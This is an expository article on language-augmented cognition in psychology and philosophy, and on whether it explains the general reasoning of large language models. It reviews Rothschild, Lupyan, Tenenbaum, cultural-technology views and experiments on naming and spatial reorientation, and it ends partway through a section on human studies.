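# Language-augmented cognition as a model for large language model capabilities: what the cognitive-science analogy supports and what it does not

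## What language-augmented cognition means and how it is applied to language models

Language-augmented cognition is the view, from psychology and the philosophy of mind, that learning and using a language makes human thinking more powerful, in addition to enabling communication. On this view, words help people think, sometimes a great deal, and some thoughts may be impossible without them. Carruthers (2002), in *The cognitive functions of language*, calls a long-standing rival view the communicative conception. It holds that language carries messages into and out of the mind, while other systems do the thinking. Some philosophers take the opposite extreme and hold that all thought requires language. Carruthers dismisses that position as too strong, and language-augmented cognition does not depend on it.

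A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. LLMs turned out to be good at much more than continuing text, and several authors connect that success with the older idea that language makes human minds more powerful. On this view, a machine that learns from language should acquire general reasoning, which is the ability to draw sound inferences across many subjects and combine information from several of them, not just recall the training text.

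### Where the idea comes from

About a hundred years ago, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that thought and speech start out separate in a child. Children think before they have language, and they also vocalise without expressing any thought. At some point the two lines of development join, "whereupon thought becomes verbal, and speech intellectual" (quoted in Wallis, 2026, *LLMs and the ZPD*).

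Hu (2022), in *Language Is Much More Than A Medium for Communication*, describes how children learn from other people to use language in thinking. When a task is too hard for a child, an adult helps in words, by reminding her of something, pointing out a feature or breaking the task into steps. Later she says the same kinds of things aloud to herself, which Vygotsky called private speech. Eventually this talk becomes silent inner speech. Both the adult's sentences and the child's own are linguistic scaffolding, a term for any support that words or sentences give to a reasoner, whether a person or a machine. Hu also asks what talking to herself adds, since a child who tells herself what to do must already know it.

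Long trains of thought wander off unless something keeps them on course, and Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, finds it plausible that reminders and exhortations in words do this. Putting a thought into a sentence also lets a person go over it at any pace and look for mistakes.

Dennett places this in a sequence of four kinds of creature, each with a better way of finding good actions than the last. Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour, and natural selection eliminates the bad designs. Skinnerian creatures try different actions and repeat those that are rewarded. Popperian creatures test actions in an inner model of the world first, so they can reject a dangerous one without trying it. Gregorian creatures, which Dennett names after the psychologist Richard Gregory, add tools that others designed to their inner model, and words are among the most important of these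 tools. On this account, people outthink chimpanzees largely because each human brain benefits from the work of millions of others. By 1996 Dennett was suggesting that minds with and without language may differ so much that "calling them both minds is a mistake". Rothschild (2025) takes up this remark in *Language and Thought* to defend the same view.

The philosopher Andy Clark worked the comparison with tools out in more detail. *Magic words* (1998), Clark's chapter on the subject, likens language to a slide rule, which turns a hard calculation into a simple act of perception. Clark counts six ways in which language aids the brain's computing. Under the names that van Cranenburgh (2008), in *Language & Thought*, gives them, and with examples mostly from Hu, they are:

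1. Memory augmentation. Notes and books hold information that the brain would otherwise have to store.
2. Environmental simplification. Labels and signs reduce a confusing scene to a few stable categories.
3. Coordination and the reduction of on-line deliberation. A to-do list settles what comes next, so that its owner need not weigh every option again each time something small changes.
4. Taming path-dependent learning. What a person can learn next depends on what she has learned already. Language lets an idea that only Joe's history could have produced travel to Mary, who may be able to take it further.
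5. Attention and resource allocation. A written reminder, or an instruction rehearsed silently, directs effort to the right thing at the right moment.
6. Data manipulation and representation. A writer who cuts and reorders an essay is also reworking the ideas in it.

*Language, embodiment, and the cognitive niche* (Clark, 2006) argues against the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that the mind translates each sentence into an inner code and has no further use for the words. Clark thinks the words remain useful as objects that a person can perceive, recall and attend to. In one of the article's examples, experimenters trained chimpanzees to associate one plastic marker, such as a yellow triangle, with pairs of identical objects, and a different marker with pairs of unlike objects. The animals could then learn, without the markers present, to judge that two shoes and two cups show the same relation,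 which chimpanzees without the training seem unable to do. The experimenters conjecture that each pair makes the animal recall an image of the triangle, so that comparing two relations becomes as easy as comparing two triangles. The experiment is stronger evidence that the training helps than that the animals recall an image.

The psychologist Gary Lupyan studies how words affect perception. In *Language Augmented Prediction* (2012), he starts from the theory that brains constantly predict their own sensory input, and proposes that words are cues that shape these predictions. In an experiment by Lupyan and Sharon Thompson-Schill, people heard either the word "dog" or a bark, then saw a picture and reported whether the two matched. The word was the more effective cue, although people judged both cues equally predictive of a dog, and its advantage grew with the delay before the picture. Lupyan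 attributes this to words selectively activating the features most typical of their category. His account does not require people to think in sentences. He warns that the strong impression of talking to oneself leads researchers to mistake that feeling for the form in which the mind holds its concepts.

### Three roles of language

These accounts cover at least three different jobs, and much of the argument about machines goes wrong when authors slide from one to another.

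When a word serves as a label, it picks out a category and directs attention to what the members share. A novice birdwatcher sees only small brown birds until a companion calls some of them "wrens" and others "sparrows". The companion tells her nothing else about the birds, but she begins to notice how the wrens hold their tails.

Language plays an inheritance role when it passes on concepts and knowledge that other people worked out. Someone who follows a bread recipe can let the dough rise for an hour without having discovered yeast or learned the timing through failed loaves, as earlier bakers did.

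Language plays the medium role when people use sentences as intermediate steps in their own reasoning. For example, a diner dividing a bill mutters "three mains at fourteen, forty-two, plus the wine, sixty, so twenty each", and could easily lose track of the sum if she had to keep quiet.

Clark's six ways that language augments thought fit roughly into these roles. Environmental simplification belongs to the label role, and the taming of path-dependent learning belongs to inheritance. Most of the others concern sentences that people use to manage their own thinking.

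In one case Dennett discusses, language's medium role was absent but the benefits of inheritance remained. Brother John, a French Canadian monk with epilepsy, had seizures that took away all his language, including inner speech, for minutes or hours. During them he could still carry out complex skills, and he said that he did not need to tell himself the words "red button on the left" to work a tape recorder. Some readers took this as evidence that sophisticated thought needs no language. Dennett replies that the monk had learned such skills with the help of language, and compares his feat to barefoot waterskiing, which is possible only for a short time and after preparation with skis. The case involves only one patient, and Dennett concedes that the original report leaves questions open.

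### The supposed counterparts in a machine

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training an LLM. Software splits a vast collection of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that did come next more probable. The usual measure of error is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to that token. If the text reads "Good morning", a network that gave "morning" a probability of 0.5 has an error of about 0.7, and one that gave it 0.01 has an error of about 4.6.

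Word frequencies are enough to predict a phrase like "Good morning", but not the next line of a medical case or a legal argument. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) argue that a large network can keep reducing its error on such text only by learning something about the world the text describes.

After training, the model produces text one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A model can therefore write intermediate steps before its answer and use them later, as the diner uses "forty-two". These written steps are called a chain of thought. The alternative is latent reasoning, in which the intermediate computation stays in the network's internal vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of being written out.

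Of the three roles, inheritance has the closest counterpart in LLMs, which is pretraining. A student can learn other people's discoveries from a textbook, and a model can be trained on the same textbook. The main difference is quantity, since an LLM takes in orders of magnitude more language than any person does.

The supposed counterpart of the label role is the vocabulary of the training text. The word "dog" appears in many contexts, and a network can predict better if it represents what those contexts have in common. The match is looser here because the birdwatcher attaches her label to something she can see, while a network that learns from text alone has only the label and the words around it. Such a network lacks what is usually called grounding, the connection of words to perception, action or the things they refer to.

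Language's role as a medium of thought corresponds to a model's chain of thought, which Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten liken to inner speech. The resemblance may be only superficial, because a model could write out sensible steps and still reach its answer by latent reasoning, in which case the written steps would not be the medium of its reasoning.

### From the human case to the machine

In *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) move from human cognition to LLMs within a few pages. They use "artificial general intelligence" to mean a system that handles a wide range of cognitive tasks in many domains without additional training. Their survey opens with a section on language as the foundation of general intelligence in biological systems. They write that human cognition is far more advanced than that of other animals, even though human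 senses and movements are not generally superior, and that researchers largely credit language for the difference. They cite Clark's six ways, Lupyan's account of words as cues and the phrase "language-augmented cognition" itself, then turn to LLMs as a route to general intelligence.

Mumuni and Mumuni's introduction does not explain why something that holds for people should hold for networks. They credit the success of LLMs mainly to very large networks and diverse training data, including images, and give no special place to language. They call the abilities of LLMs "superficial and brittle" and argue that language is not enough without embodiment (which they stretch to include the capacity to feel sensations), grounding, a grasp of cause and effect, and a memory that accumulates experience. If they are right, "foundation" is an odd word for what language provides, because a human infant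 has a body and a memory before she has any words. Their low estimate of LLMs dates from January 2025, and models now reason well across many fields, though how much of that ability comes from language is a separate question.

Set out in steps, the inference runs:

1. Language amplifies human cognition.
2. It does so by certain mechanisms, namely the label, inheritance and medium roles.
3. Those mechanisms operate in an LLM.
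4. So an LLM should show general reasoning.

Step 4 does not follow from the other three. Van Cranenburgh illustrates augmentation with a crane, which augments its operator's strength, but a crane cannot lift anything without an operator. The argument also needs the premise that the network already has, or can learn from text, whatever language amplifies in people.

Each step can be tested in a different way. Psychologists test step 1 with verbal interference, in which they occupy a person's language faculty, for example by having the person repeat words, and see whether performance on another task gets worse. Step 2 has to fit what neuroscientists know about the language network, the human brain areas that respond selectively to understanding and producing language. If those areas show little activity while people reason, language has a smaller role as a medium of thought. A related distinction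 is between formal competence, the mastery of a language's rules and patterns, and functional competence, the ability to use the language for reasoning, knowledge and social understanding. For step 3, researchers can alter a model's chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. For step 4, they can change the training data. One method is pre-pretraining, a short stage on other data, often artificial, before pretraining on natural language. A large gain from data that contains no language would weaken the case that language is responsible for the model's capabilities.

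What counts as success also depends on what an author wants from the inference. It has had little success as a prediction. Rothschild recalls that few people in the mid-2010s expected text-based AI to get as far as it did. Dennett came near the idea in 1994, though he offered more a good question than a forecast. He complained that descriptions of ambitious AI systems didn't indicate which features, if any, depended on the system's having acquired a natural language.

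More often, authors use the inference to explain why LLMs reason well, attributing their success to language. Because this explanation is offered after the fact, it has to account for that success better than the alternatives, which include network size, the amount of data and later training on problems. Rothschild and Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten favour language and also argue in reverse, taking the success of LLMs as evidence that language is important in human minds. Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues (2025), in *The role of language in human and machine intelligence*, make the reverse argument more cautiously, describing LLMs as an "existence proof" of what is learnable from language in principle. People may still learn the same things in some other way.

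The analogy can also be used to predict the limits of LLMs, and these are its riskiest predictions. If language is what LLMs share with people, they should do well where words help people and worse where people rely on perception or wordless skill. Scale alone would not obviously produce that pattern. However, Sean Trott points out in the same symposium that a test that measures one ability in people may measure something else in a model, so the results need careful interpretation.

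### A mind before language

All four accounts of the human case assume that language builds on cognitive abilities a person already has, which an LLM lacks at the start. Vygotsky holds that children think before they talk. In Lupyan's experiments, words act on a brain that already predicts what it will see. Dennett denies that words enter a blank slate, and cites evidence from the psychologist Frank Keil that children have an innate head start on concepts such as being alive and owning, so the matching words "find homes already partially built". Clark holds that language complements the brain's own ways of working and doesn't need to copy them.

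Clark's best illustration is exact number, which he takes from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene. People have a basic capacity to tell one, two and three things apart, and another to estimate larger amounts, which can distinguish 8 dots from 16 but fails when the amounts are closer. Hardly anyone can picture 98 things as distinct from 97, but anyone who can count knows that "98" names a distinct quantity. On Dehaene's model, thinking of an exact number like 98 requires the number word and the older capacities together.

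An LLM has no older capacities of this kind when pretraining begins. It has to extract any sense of quantity, space or other minds from its training data, which is mostly text. A person adds language to a mind that already perceives and acts, whereas an LLM develops nearly all its capacities through training on text. This difference may not matter, because people who perceive and act wrote the text, and it may hold enough information about their world for a network to reconstruct what a child learns through her senses. The missing premise would then be true and the inference would hold, even though the LLM acquired these capacities differently from a child. If the text holds too little of this information, an LLM should do well on things people write about in detail and poorly on things they seldom write down.

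Vygotsky's account can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Wallis argues that LLMs do the prelinguistic kind of thinking, completing familiar sequences of behaviour, but with words. On this view, a model that plays chess is completing a record of moves and need not represent the pieces. Someone would still have to teach it to think with symbols. Vygotsky's child learns this in conversation with adults, which pretraining does not provide. Wallis's main evidence is a simulated robot that finds its way through a maze by completing remembered sequences. The robot shows that completion can look like planning in a simple setting, but it is weak evidence about LLMs, and Rothschild cites direct evidence that some LLMs build internal models of the world.

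## The argument that language makes general reasoning possible

Extending the argument from people to machines requires explaining why text would give a network the abilities that a child brings to learning language. Rothschild's explanation is the format of language, which encodes the facts people care about in very little data. Lupyan and colleagues, in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, put more emphasis on vocabulary, which preserves distinctions that earlier speakers worked out. These are the two fullest defences of the idea that language gives LLMs their general reasoning ability, and both also draw conclusions about human minds.

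### Language as a compact format

Rothschild treats the development of AI as an enormous experiment in cognitive science. Engineers have trained networks of many designs on many kinds of data, and he thinks the result that stands out is that only systems trained extensively on natural language are good at general reasoning. He counts a system as a general reasoner if its inferences are reasonably good across a wide range of domains, in the psychological sense in which number, location and the behaviour of agents with goals are each a domain.

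Rothschild sets a modest bar for general reasoning. In his example, from August 2024, GPT-4o was asked what happens to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It answered, assuming the roll was lying on its side, that the roll would move towards the low side at a speed that depended on slope and friction, and might fall off. Rothschild contrasts this with an imaginary "fluent idiot", a machine that has mastered English but cannot reason. When asked why American states have different birds as mascots, it replies that birds build nests in many states. General reasoning in an LLM is therefore something more than fluency.

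The claim that other systems lack general reasoning is easier to attack. Networks that play Go or video games well need far more practice at each game than a person does. LLMs also need far more training than people, so Rothschild's objection is that no amount of training has produced a system that picks up an unfamiliar game as fast as a person can. He says a system trained without language would refute him if it learned new games at a human rate, or if it continued videos in ways that showed a grasp of causes, agents and number. The claim can therefore be tested by comparing AI systems directly, and a new system could prove it wrong.

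To explain the result, Rothschild starts from board games, which neural networks mastered early. Each turn offers a limited set of moves, and a short description captures the whole position. Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen has neither advantage. Text makes open-ended situations somewhat like a board game, because the network always chooses from a fixed list of tokens. Chess notation is also compact but can describe only chess, while video can show almost anything but includes a lot of detail. Language is compact and can describe nearly anything. Rothschild thinks this combination makes general inference tractable, meaning achievable with the available data and computing power.

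He gives less credit to language's expressive power, which philosophers praise more often, because a large neural network can already approximate any well-behaved function. Text saves the network the work of abstraction. A network that learns from images has to discover which patterns of pixels amount to a theft, but text already contains the word "stolen."

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that compression is useful only for communication. Speech is slow, so a sentence has to leave out most of a thought, but he says "thick cables" inside the head can carry as much information as anyone needs. Rothschild replies that even if the brain can move all that information easily, every irrelevant detail makes it harder to draw a conclusion.

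### A stolen bicycle in bits

Rothschild illustrates the point with a bicycle theft. He writes that the words "your bicycle has been stolen" take about 192 bits to store, while a 15-second video of the theft takes about 12,000,000. The video figure is correct, since 15 seconds at 100 kilobytes per second is 1,500,000 bytes, or 12,000,000 bits. The example does contain two errors, but neither affects the argument. The text figure is slightly low because it leaves out the four spaces. With them, the message has 28 characters and needs 224 bits at 8 bits per character, which makes the video about 54,000 times as large as the message instead of 62,500 times. Rothschild also says that the same amount of data could hold all of *War and Peace*, but by his own figure of 3 megabytes for the novel, it would hold half.

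A more serious difficulty is that file size does not measure how hard something is to predict. An uncompressed recording of a blank wall can be as large as anyone likes, and after the first frame it is trivial to predict. A password of 28 random characters takes up 224 bits, exactly as much as the message about the bicycle, and nobody can predict any of it. What matters is how probability is spread over the possible continuations. The standard measure is entropy:

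H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible outcome, and the sum runs over all of them. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, although a plain list of its results takes up as much space as the fair coin's. Rothschild concedes in a footnote that prediction is really about the probability distribution, and adds that language is extremely predictable as well as discrete.

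His example partly withstands this objection, because video files are normally compressed and compression removes much of what is predictable. A good part of those 12,000,000 bits is therefore hard to predict, but most of that part concerns moving leaves, shadows and camera noise. An onlooker who sees a man with bolt cutters and expects him to ride away has predicted what matters without predicting any pixels. The size of the file therefore does not show that the useful prediction is harder to make from video.

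The argument is stronger when applied to training. A network that learns by prediction gets credit for every bit it predicts, relevant or not. Even if the theft accounted for the full 224 bits, that would be about 0.002 per cent of the video. The network could remove nearly all of its avoidable error by learning about light and texture before it gained anything from learning what thieves do. In text, the writer has already left out the light and texture. Rothschild comes close to this version of the argument when he concludes that a system trained on language gets more useful training in the same amount of time.

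As stated, the argument does not separate the effect of language from the effect of abstraction. If engineers trained a network to predict an abstract summary of the next scene instead of its pixels, and this produced general reasoning, abstraction would explain the result, and language would be only one way to achieve that abstraction.

Other researchers emphasize what the same compression loses. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a team from Meta and New York University calls text a lossy compression of reality and compares language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who know only the shadows on the wall. Whether the loss matters depends on the task. For example, the sentence "Your bicycle has been stolen" is enough for an insurance claim but doesn't help anyone work out how the thief got past the lock.

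### Vocabulary as other people's discoveries

Lupyan and colleagues also think compactness is important, but for them it also matters that many generations have tried out the words. Hardly anyone could invent number words, yet children readily learn them along with the rest of their language. People who have no number words struggle with exact quantities even when they live in a society that counts. The vocabulary of any language contains thousands of abstractions like these, which are much easier to learn than to reinvent. Rothschild's argument, by contrast, would work just as well for a language that one person invented last week, provided that it was compact and could describe anything.

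Lupyan and colleagues then extend the argument from vocabulary to a model of the world. People write in terms of the categories and causes they see in the world, so regularities in their text reflect regularities in the world as they understand it. Lupyan and colleagues therefore expect a strong learner to recover the structure behind the text, which they call "the world through human eyes". They count causal links as part of this structure, though many researchers had thought no system could learn such links by passive observation, let alone from text. They also point out that LLMs acquire abilities once regarded as prerequisites for language, such as working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, even though an untrained network has none of them.

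The argument does not show that a network must recover this structure. Training rewards anything that lowers the error, so a shortcut that works on the training text is rewarded as much as an accurate model of the world. Larger and more varied collections of text leave fewer shortcuts that work everywhere, which increases the pressure towards an accurate model but does not guarantee one. Experiments are needed to determine how much structure a given LLM recovers.

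Lupyan and colleagues make a falsifiable prediction. They expect AI systems trained without language to be capable of the kinds of intelligence found in other animals, but to struggle with analogies, a sophisticated understanding of other minds, and the wide range of skills that people learn for reasons other than survival.

### Two rival explanations

Some psychologists and social scientists agree that LLMs depend on what people have written, but deny that this makes them anything like minds. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) describes LLMs as cultural technologies that, like writing, print and libraries, give people access to what others have found out. On this view, LLMs are very good at imitation, which includes recombining known ideas, but poor at innovation, which requires finding out something new from the world itself.

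Yiu and colleagues tested this by asking people and models to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, which people associate with compasses, a round-bottomed teapot, which would do the job, and a stove. Over a series of such problems, 42 children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85 per cent of the time and 30 adults 96 per cent. GPT-4 chose it 76 per cent of the time and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, only 9 per cent. When asked which objects go together, GPT-4 scored 83 per cent, close to the human figures. Even in 2023, then, GPT-4 came within ten points of the children at choosing the useful object, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that learning from text cannot produce this kind of innovation.

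Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, extend the comparison to markets and bureaucracies, which also summarize what huge numbers of people know, as a market price does. They say the models' success rests on libraries, the Web and the people who rate the models' answers, and that the learning algorithms are not the key to it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is in effect drawing on thousands of earlier job applicants. Their coauthor, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, writes more bluntly that LLMs are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval" (Shalizi (2025)).

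In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi argue that a statistical model that aims at good average performance gives up accuracy in rare cases to gain it in common ones, so it should do badly on "anything genuinely novel". LLMs now find new proofs in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of this prediction. A defender could reply that a new proof recombines known methods, but so do most human proofs, and a prediction that allows for them rules out very little. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) acknowledges a related "mild tension" between its denial that AI systems are best modelled as humanlike minds and its reliance on them as instruments for predicting human culture.

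This view and Rothschild's could both be right, because they credit different properties of the same text, namely its compact format and the human reasoning it records. Rothschild notes that an LLM benefits from exposure to a great deal of information expressed in a language, not from possessing the language itself. A model trained on text in a compact format but with no worthwhile content would be fluent without being intelligent. A network would also gain little from a record of human reasoning if the format made it impossible to learn from.

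The other rival view, which does compete with this argument, is that large-scale prediction on any richly structured data would lead to general reasoning, and that text merely came first. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue for video in *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making*, because the internet has plenty of it, a network can learn to predict the next frame as it would the next token, and video captures facts about the physical world that are hard to put into words. They also admit that language models have had a large practical impact while video generation has mostly stayed within media entertainment. Rothschild calls it unwarranted optimism to assume that deep learning will overcome every such obstacle. That is a fair comment on the evidence of 2024, but it is no reason to think the obstacles are permanent.

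Suppose someone trained a very large network only on silent film of people cooking, mending engines and playing with children, with no visible writing. If prediction on rich data is enough for general reasoning, the network should become a general reasoner. Rothschild would expect the detail to overwhelm it. The cultural-technology view suggests a result in between, since film conveys plenty of human skill but little of the reasoning behind it. Studying LLMs more closely can't show which prediction is right, because LLMs have the compact format, the recorded reasoning and the scale all at once.

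### Whether the argument goes in a circle

Lupyan and colleagues reason both from LLMs to humans and from humans to LLMs. They argue that because language is excellent training for neural networks, it may matter more to human intelligence than cognitive scientists have assumed. They also argue that the success of LLMs is "less surprising" once human intelligence is seen as a collective product that depends on language. Either argument is reasonable alone. But if the human case is the reason for crediting language with the success of LLMs, that success cannot also be independent proof of the human case.

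A theory may of course gain support when something it predicts comes true. How much support depends on what the alternatives predict. Let H be the claim that language greatly strengthens human reasoning, and E the fact that networks trained on text reason well. By Bayes' rule:

odds on H after E = odds on H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Suppose a person is 50 per cent confident that language makes general reasoning possible in people (H). She thinks LLMs had a 60 per cent chance of succeeding if H is true and a 50 per cent chance if it is false. Their success then raises her odds on H by a factor of 1.2, which takes her confidence to about 55 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the rival explanations are reasons to keep the chance of success if H is false high. If recorded reasoning or scale alone is enough, LLMs would have succeeded whatever language does for people. She also has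 to count their success only once. If it has already made her more confident in H, she can't count it again on the grounds that H explains it well.

The claim that language makes general reasoning possible in people needs evidence that does not involve LLMs. Lupyan and colleagues cite some, including studies of deaf children who grew up without a conventional sign language and experiments that interfere with people's use of language during a task. If those studies establish the claim, LLMs can add a little support.

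Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, argue that LLMs alone tell us very little about how people acquire language or how it evolved, because LLMs behave like speakers but do so through different processes.

Rothschild avoids most of this trouble by claiming less. In his introduction, he says that the results support Dennett's "radical thesis" about adding language to a mind, but by the last part of the chapter he offers only a possibility proof, which needs just one example. Fodor had dismissed the idea that a system could learn to reason in a natural language without already having an inner language of thought. An LLM starts without one and learns to reason anyway, so such learning is possible. This leaves open how humans learn to reason.

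Rothschild sets out substantial limits. LLMs have much less innate structure than people, train on far more language, and "lack all of the non-linguistic capacities of human minds". He grants that people learn to divide the world into objects, agents and causes largely without words, and that language must to a significant degree reflect those divisions instead of creating them. He does claim that language may make some inferences much easier for people, which is compatible with Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson's view that no form of thought tested so far requires language.

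### Minds that think before they speak

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, MIT cognitive scientist Tenenbaum (2026) calls the LLM route to intelligence "backward". He considers language a human superpower and a medium of thought, but points out that children learn about objects and other people before they can talk. Mice navigate and handle objects without any text, using brains about a thousand times smaller than ours. Both children and mice start with a capacity to model the world and choose actions, which language later extends in children. LLM developers instead start with language and hope that the rest will emerge.

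He sees the drawback of this in the uneven abilities of LLMs. He reports that in December 2025 GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME, one of the hardest American high-school mathematics contests, but less than 75 per cent on a contest for third and fourth graders, which a child would master first.

Tenenbaum's alternative relies less on the LLM. In one experiment, the LLM translated each description of red and yellow blocks on a table into a few short programs, and each program simulated a bump to the table a few times. The averaged results predicted people's guesses about whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off, almost as well as an earlier model that used pictures. A later prototype estimates athletes' strength and effort from race results, and can incorporate unusual new facts, such as a competitor's stomach virus.

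This account of children is hard to dispute, and Rothschild accepts most of it, but it is weaker as an objection to language-trained machines. A machine need not acquire abilities in the same order as a child, especially when it learns from text written by adults who already have all of them. Tenenbaum acknowledges that his systems are small prototypes, and he judges them by how closely they match human answers, which is different from reasoning well. In the athletics prototype, the general knowledge about effort and illness comes from an LLM, so language supplies much of the thinking even in that system.

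The objection from Vygotsky also concerns order, but here the missing stage comes after pretraining, not before it. Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, borrows a scene from Wittgenstein in which a bricklayer calls "block!" or "slab!" and a child fetches one. The child needs only to connect a sound with a way of carrying things. After helping with enough towers, she will reach for a pyramid once the third block is in place, without knowing what a tower is or what the bricklayer wants. The bricklayer assumes she shares his plan and treats her accordingly, which gradually teaches her to think in terms of things and plans. Wallis believes LLMs, like the child before this teaching, lack some tools for thought.

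One reply is that modern LLMs do get a kind of teaching after pretraining, when people rate their answers or they practise on problems with known solutions. Wallis describes his own example of a missing tool, the addition of very large numbers, in the past tense. His account is also hard to test, because nearly any success can be redescribed as the completion of a familiar routine, and he doesn't say what an LLM would have to do to show that it had gone beyond one.

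### How much language each learner gets

People become general reasoners from a tiny fraction of the language that an LLM needs. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears between 100,000 and a million words a month. By age 20, that comes to between 30 million words and, for a keen reader, 400 million. The table compares these totals with Frank's figures for two earlier models and the figure for a small Llama model in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025).

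| Model | Training tokens | Multiple of 400 million words | Multiple of 30 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 500 billion | 1,250 | 17,000 |
| Chinchilla | 1 trillion | 2,500 | 33,000 |
| Llama-3.2-3b | 9 trillion | 22,500 | 300,000 |

Frank put the gap at three to five orders of magnitude, and a later talk, *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models* (Frank, 2025), raised the top of the range to six. At 30,000 words a day, a person would need more than 800,000 years to take in the Llama model's training text. Other estimates of human exposure fall inside Frank's range. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives fewer than 100 million words by age 13. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives about 350 million by college age, with the caveat that a word heard in a rich setting and a token of bare text are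 not really the same unit.

People need less language than LLMs do, which suggests that language plays different roles in the two. Frank offers three explanations for the gap: evolution has given infants a head start, children connect words with what they see and touch, and adults talk with them rather than just near them. Part of the gap may also come from testing, since researchers give children simpler tasks and more help than they give models.

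Children and language models differ in how their word learning progresses, as well as in how much language they learn from. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), researchers trained small networks on 24 million words of recorded conversation with children. Children's word learning speeds up as they gain experience, but the networks' word learning did not.

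Rothschild can reply that his claim concerns what a system can do after training, however long the training takes. That protects the possibility proof but doesn't support the idea that LLMs show how language works in people. A more ambitious reply, which *Symbols and grounding in large language models* mentioned in 2023 as still untested, is that training an LLM mimics human evolution rather than a child's development, so comparing it with one person's lifetime is unfair. This would account for the numbers, but it would also support Tenenbaum's point. Language did not exist for most of evolutionary history, so whatever head start evolution gave human infants came largely from something else.

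## How people reason when words are supplied, blocked or missing

If language strengthens human reasoning, people should do better at a task when they are given a useful new word, and worse when they lose the use of words or never learned the relevant ones. Psychologists have tested all three predictions in people, without reference to LLMs.

### Names that make categories easier to learn

In *Finding categories through words* (Zettersten and Lupyan, 2020), 50 adults learned by trial and error which coloured discs belonged in box A and which in box B. Each disc had three coloured slices. One slice always indicated the right box, while the other two were less reliable. Half the participants saw colours with familiar names, such as blue and orange, and the other half saw colours that people find hard to name, such as a murky mustard and a greyish pink. Over 24 trials, the first group chose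 the right box 84.0 per cent of the time and the second group 67.7 per cent. The difference was 1.01 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large.

To choose the colours, Zettersten and Lupyan used nearly three million answers from an online survey in which people typed names for colours. They measured agreement with an index that ecologists use for the diversity of species:

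D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of answers for a colour and nᵢ is the number of people who gave the i-th name. D is the chance that two answers picked at random are the same. If six people out of ten type "red" and four type "pink", D is (30 + 12) / 90, or about 0.47. If the other four all type different words, D falls to 0.33. The easy colours in the experiment had a D above 0.6 and the hard ones had a D below 0.13.

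Blue and orange may be easier to tell apart than mustard and greyish pink, which would explain the result even if names played no role, so Zettersten and Lupyan repeated the experiment with red and brown as the deciding colours. By a standard measure, red and brown are more similar than the mustard and the pink, but people still learned the nameable categories better (d = 0.62). Across the two experiments, 18 of the 100 participants still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong at the end, and 16 of those 18 had the hard-to-name colours.

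Five more experiments, some with colours and some with shapes, gave effects between 0.46 and 1.12. The smallest effect (95 per cent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.83) came from the most tightly controlled experiment, in which 119 people learned categories of tangram figures. Both groups saw the same figures, rotated to be easier to name for one group and harder for the other. This effect is probably the fairest estimate of what a name contributes, though rotating a figure can also make it harder to see as anything in particular.

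Zettersten et al. (2023) found the same advantage in 90 adults (d = 1.06) and a smaller one in 97 children aged four to six (d = 0.57 in the last block of trials). Children who knew more of the unusual colour words did better with the unusual colours. Differences between the colours can't explain this, since all these children saw the same ones, but the children who knew more words may well be ahead in other ways. The researchers think names help by making hypotheses compact, so that "it's the red ones" is easier to propose, remember and reject than "it's the pinkish-purplish ones".

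New names also help people learn categories. In 2007 Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland taught students to distinguish aliens they should approach from aliens they should avoid. Some students also learned a nonsense name for each kind, and they learned the distinction faster. Because the names added no information beyond what the feedback had already given, this is good evidence for the label role of language.

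### Searching a room while repeating speech

Most of the argument about blocking words concerns experiments in a small rectangular room. When an experimenter shows a rat food in one corner of a rectangular box, then takes the rat out, disorients it and puts it back, it searches the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one equally often. Both corners have, for example, a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right, so the rat seems to be using the shape of the box. It ignores the smells and the brightness of the walls, which differ between the two corners. Toddlers make the same mistake in a small white room with one blue wall, but adults go to the correct corner.

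In *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999) proposed that adults succeed by using phrases like "left of the blue wall". Such a phrase can combine a direction with a colour because grammar lets people join words about any subject. Hermer-Vazquez had already found that children aged five to seven did better at this kind of task if they used "left" and "right" in their own speech. Age, vocabulary size and non-verbal intelligence did not predict success.

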